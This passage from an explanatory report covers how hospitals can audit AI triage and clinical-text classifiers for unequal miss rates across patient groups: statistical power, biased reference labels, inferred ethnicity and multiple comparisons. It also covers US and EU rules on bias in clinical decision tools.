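|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 27 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 | 123 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 10 | 112 | 17 | 16 of 16 |

The race gap was larger than the food security gap but reached significance less often, because race divided the patients into five groups and the smallest had only about nine true cases. A report of "no significant difference by age" would be correct but easy to misread, because the data could not reliably have revealed even a gap three times as large as the one observed. The formula is only a rough guide, as the disability result shows, but publishing its output beside each "no difference" would still help readers judge how much weight to give that finding.

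### When the recorded diagnoses are wrong

A larger sample doesn't help if the reference labels are wrong in different ways for different groups. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people with an illness, and clinicians have recorded it in 90 people in Group A and 60 in Group B. The tool finds 81 of the recorded cases in Group A, 54 in Group B, and none of the unrecorded cases in either group. An audit based on the recorded cases would calculate a sensitivity of 90% for both groups, even though the tool found 81% of the people with the illness in Group A and 54% in Group B.

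| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the illness | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded by clinicians | 90 | 60 |
| Flagged by the tool | 81 | 54 |
| Measured false negative rate | 9 of 90 = 10% | 6 of 60 = 10% |
| True false negative rate | 19 of 100 = 19% | 46 of 100 = 46% |

The audit finds identical error rates, but the tool misses more than twice as many patients in Group B. Using a million records would make the audit's result more precise but would not correct it.

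The example assumes that the tool finds none of the unrecorded cases. This is pessimistic but not absurd for software that reads notes, because doctors rarely write about an illness they don't suspect. If the tool found half of these cases, the true false negative rates would be 14% in Group A and 26% in Group B. But an audit based on the records would count the extra finds as false positives, five in Group A and 20 in Group B. The tool would therefore look less accurate because it found more cases, particularly in the group whose cases doctors had missed more often.

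A hospital can estimate how much unrecorded cases matter before it has better data. If the tool catches 90% of recorded cases and no unrecorded ones, its true miss rate is 1 minus 0.9 times the share of cases that clinicians recorded. If they recorded 75% of cases, the tool misses 32.5%. Publishing the miss rate for several plausible recording rates would be more honest than publishing only the 10% measured on recorded cases.

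Better reference labels come from outside the process that produced the notes, such as a questionnaire given to every patient or a laboratory test. Checking what patients did next is a weaker substitute. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a US evaluation that compared a COVID-19 self-triage tool's advice with patients' visits to an emergency department within 48 hours. Of the patients whose cases the tool rated as emergencies, 53% did not go. Some of them may not have needed to, and others may have been unable to afford it or get there. If cost keeps one group at home, this method counts correct warnings to that group as false alarms and wrong reassurance as correct.

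### Missed cases in daily use

Once a tool is running, a hospital learns quickly about its false flags because staff follow them up, but it learns much less about missed cases because staff rarely check unflagged patients. The hospital can review a random sample of unflagged patients, but the sample will usually contain few missed cases. If 1% of unflagged patients have the condition, a sample of 500 will contain about five.

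Five missed cases in a sample of 500 give only a rough estimate of the tool's overall error rate. If the hospital has 10,000 unflagged patients and 200 correctly flagged ones, the sample suggests that the tool missed 100 patients, a false negative rate of 33%. But the 95% confidence interval for 5 in 500 runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the tool could have missed anywhere from about 33 to 232 patients, and its false negative rate could be anywhere from 14% to 54%. The five cases might split three and two, or four and one, between two patient groups, but neither split would reliably show whether the tool misses more patients in one group. Reviewers would have to read about 2,300 charts from each group to detect a difference between 1% missed in one and 2% in the other with the usual 80% power.

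Reviewers can find more cases for the same effort by sampling more heavily from patients who scored just below the threshold. If 5% of these patients have the condition, 500 of their charts should yield about 25 cases. The hospital must then weight the results by the number of patients in each score range, and reviewers still have to read some charts from the lowest range. A patient whose notes barely mention the illness may score very low, and these are the most important patients to find in an audit of unequal documentation.

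Some hospitals may prefer continuous monitoring to occasional audits. Roy and colleagues simulated a monitor that calculates the error-rate gap over successive windows of 1,200 patients, adds up increases above the gap's usual level, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. How often it raised false alarms or missed changes depended more on the simulated population than on the disease, so a limit tuned on one hospital's patients may not suit another's. The simulation also gave the monitor every patient's true outcome, which a working hospital doesn't have.

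A classifier needs to be audited again after it is corrected. When Roy and colleagues recalibrated scores separately for each insurance group, the error-rate gap narrowed in 19 of 48 simulated runs and widened in 28. Adding a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in all 48 runs, by an average of 28.5 percentage points compared with the uncorrected model. Recalibration had removed the racial gap in the opioid audit, but a hospital using the same method could not assume it would get the same result.

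### Patients whose group is unknown

Auditors can't compare groups if nobody recorded who belongs to them. Zhu and colleagues note that health records often document race and ethnicity unreliably, and Anadria and colleagues found that most of the fairness studies they reviewed did not explain where their group labels came from.

Researchers can guess patients' ethnicity when it isn't recorded. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier that reads pathology reports and identifies the tumours that the cancer registry of British Columbia, Canada, must record. The registry has no data on ethnicity, so the researchers used software that infers it from first and last names, trained on the US census, Florida's voter register and Wikipedia. They used only the records for which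 the software could make a guess, 11,576 of 30,400, and merged everyone it did not label White into a single group of about 1,270 records. The classifier caught 98% of reportable tumours in both groups.

The result is reassuring about large differences between the two groups, but wrong guesses about group membership tend to make a gap look smaller than it is. If the true false negative rates are 32% and 17% in two groups of equal size, and the software assigns 20% of each group to the other, the measured rates become 29% and 20%. The 15-point gap then looks like 9 points, and the audit needs about 357 true cases per group to detect the gap instead of 128. Real guesses are probably worse in one respect, because their errors are not random. A method based on names will tend to mistake Black patients with English surnames for White ones. It also can't classify some names, including those in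 about 62% of the registry's test records.

Merging small groups hides differences between them. If a tenth of the reportable tumours in the merged group came from one community, and the classifier missed 11% of those but only 1% of the rest, the group's overall miss rate would still be the reported 2%. Gondara and colleagues had good reason to merge the groups, since many were too small to analyse separately, but their result can't support a claim about any one of them. Errors by this classifier would distort cancer statistics more than anyone's treatment.

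Dividing patients more finely means making more comparisons, which raises the chance of a false finding. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if none exists. Roy and colleagues made 240 comparisons, so they would have expected about 12 false findings without a correction. A strict correction for 20 comparisons raises the number of true cases needed to detect a difference between rates of 32% and 17% from 128 to about 244 per group. The largest simulated gap in Roy and colleagues' study, about 70 points, was between groups defined by both race and insurance. They did not test it for significance because the smallest combined groups held only 30 to 45 patients. A sensible compromise is to choose a few comparisons in advance, on clinical grounds, and report the rest as leads for further study.

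Auditors also leave out patients whose language the tool was not built for, as researchers did in two of the studies of portal messages. When Anadria and colleagues searched a major public archive of medical data in October 2023, they found only two databases in languages other than English, one in Spanish and one in Brazilian Portuguese. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (2026) raises the concern that tools calibrated mainly on majority-language patients will give too little priority to people who describe their symptoms differently. Including these patients would help only if the audit reported their results separately, because an overall figure can hide a high miss rate in a small group.

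### How often researchers check

Evaluations of triage tools seldom compare error rates between patient groups. Alamoudi and colleagues looked for studies that measured the safety of AI triage with real patients in general practice. They screened 1,428 records and found four studies that qualified. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, so the review contains no evidence about machine learning or LLMs. None of the studies compared triage accuracy between groups. Three recorded patients' age and sex, and one recorded race, but none recorded language.

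These studies could have supported few comparisons between patient groups, even if researchers had attempted them. An evaluation of a Dutch app had 4,456 respondents but checked the app's advice against a nurse's for only 126. The evaluation of the COVID-19 tool reported that it recognised 87.5% of patients who went to an emergency department, but that was 14 of only 16 people. Meanwhile, Alamoudi and colleagues report that general practices in England increasingly use AI to route online consultation requests, of which they received 8.3 million in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier.

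More evidence exists for hospital emergency departments, but little of it concerns equity. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, October 2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage technology, only three of which evaluated AI models that process free text. The studies seldom reported analyses by patient group. The review judged just one of 14 prediction-model studies to have a low overall risk of bias. Bias here means statistical bias, which makes a study's results misleading.

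The review's equity figures are projections from reported results and add no new evidence. Ashour and colleagues took the changes in sensitivity reported for different patient groups and calculated how many missed cases they would prevent if 2.5% of patients were critically ill. At that rate, 10,000 visits include 250 critically ill patients, so the 7.7-point improvement that Hinson and colleagues reported for Black patients would mean about 19 fewer missed cases. The projections rest largely on that one study, which the review rated at serious risk of bias because it compared periods before and after the tool was introduced, with no control group. The cost estimates for each group also left out false positives. Ashour and colleagues describe the figures as projections that do not demonstrate any reduction in inequity.

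Anadria and colleagues searched for fairness research on clinical text in general and identified 24 fairness studies among the 355 papers returned. The share of all clinical text tools that get an audit must be far lower than 24 in 355, because the search looked specifically for work on fairness. The 24 studies concentrated on the larger disadvantaged groups, leaving little evidence on people with disabilities or psychiatric diagnoses. Most did not explain why they had chosen a particular measure of fairness, which matters because the common measures can't all be satisfied at once.

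### The legal duty to look for bias

A US federal rule, section 92.210 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, already requires healthcare providers to look for some of these problems. The government issued it in 2024 as part of a set of non-discrimination rules, which are published on GovInfo. The rule was in force in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, and Lexaris' August 2026 copy, *45 CFR Part 92*, still lists it.

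The rule covers any tool, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions. Receiving Medicare payments is enough to make a provider subject to it (DLA Piper, 2024). Providers must not discriminate through these tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring those characteristics, and try to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one they identify.

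The duty to identify tools clearly covers a triage model whose prompt includes the patient's sex. It may not cover a classifier that reads only medical concept codes, because that classifier may have no input that measures race. Such a classifier can still miss far more Black patients than White ones, and the general ban on discrimination still applies to it. Classifiers that read notes mentioning a patient's age or sex in passing fall between these two cases. The rule also doesn't specify which test to use or how many cases to examine, so a hospital could make a reasonable effort and still run an audit too small to detect a disparity.

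McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* reports that some commenters wanted algorithm developers to share liability, and that the government declined. Responsibility therefore rests with the hospital, which has the data on its patients' outcomes, but a small hospital may have neither the statisticians nor enough cases to do an audit.

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach. It places most duties on developers and applies the strictest ones to systems it classes as high-risk. These include "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. Developers of such systems will have to adopt practices to detect, prevent and correct biases that could endanger people's health or lead to illegal discrimination.

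That duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for listed uses in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI systems that count as high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under EU product-safety law, the duty applies from 2 August 2028. National Law Review gives medical devices as an example.

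The date that applies to a triage tool depends on what the tool does. The European Commission's *Essential Services* says that a system for prioritising emergency patients is high-risk under the list if it performs no clinical assessment or diagnosis. The same applies to a chatbot that sorts people in a mental health crisis by urgency. A tool that does assess patients clinically will often be a medical device and so have the later date. The two kinds of tool are hard to separate, because assigning an urgency level from symptoms looks much like clinical assessment. Software that sorts ordinary portal messages is even harder to classify, since most of those messages are not emergencies. The Commission published draft guidelines on these classifications in May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

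The July regulation did make it easier to run audits that need sensitive data such as ethnicity. European data protection law restricts the use of such data, which can prevent developers from checking whether a tool treats ethnic groups equally. A new article lets developers use it to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be enough. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Hospitals and other users of high-risk systems get the same permission, which does not oblige them to look for bias. The permission also does not help when a registry never recorded ethnicity.

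The Act exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. But a private hospital could install a triage classifier in 2027 and use it indefinitely without the developer having to meet the Act's requirements on bias, as long as the design does not change significantly.
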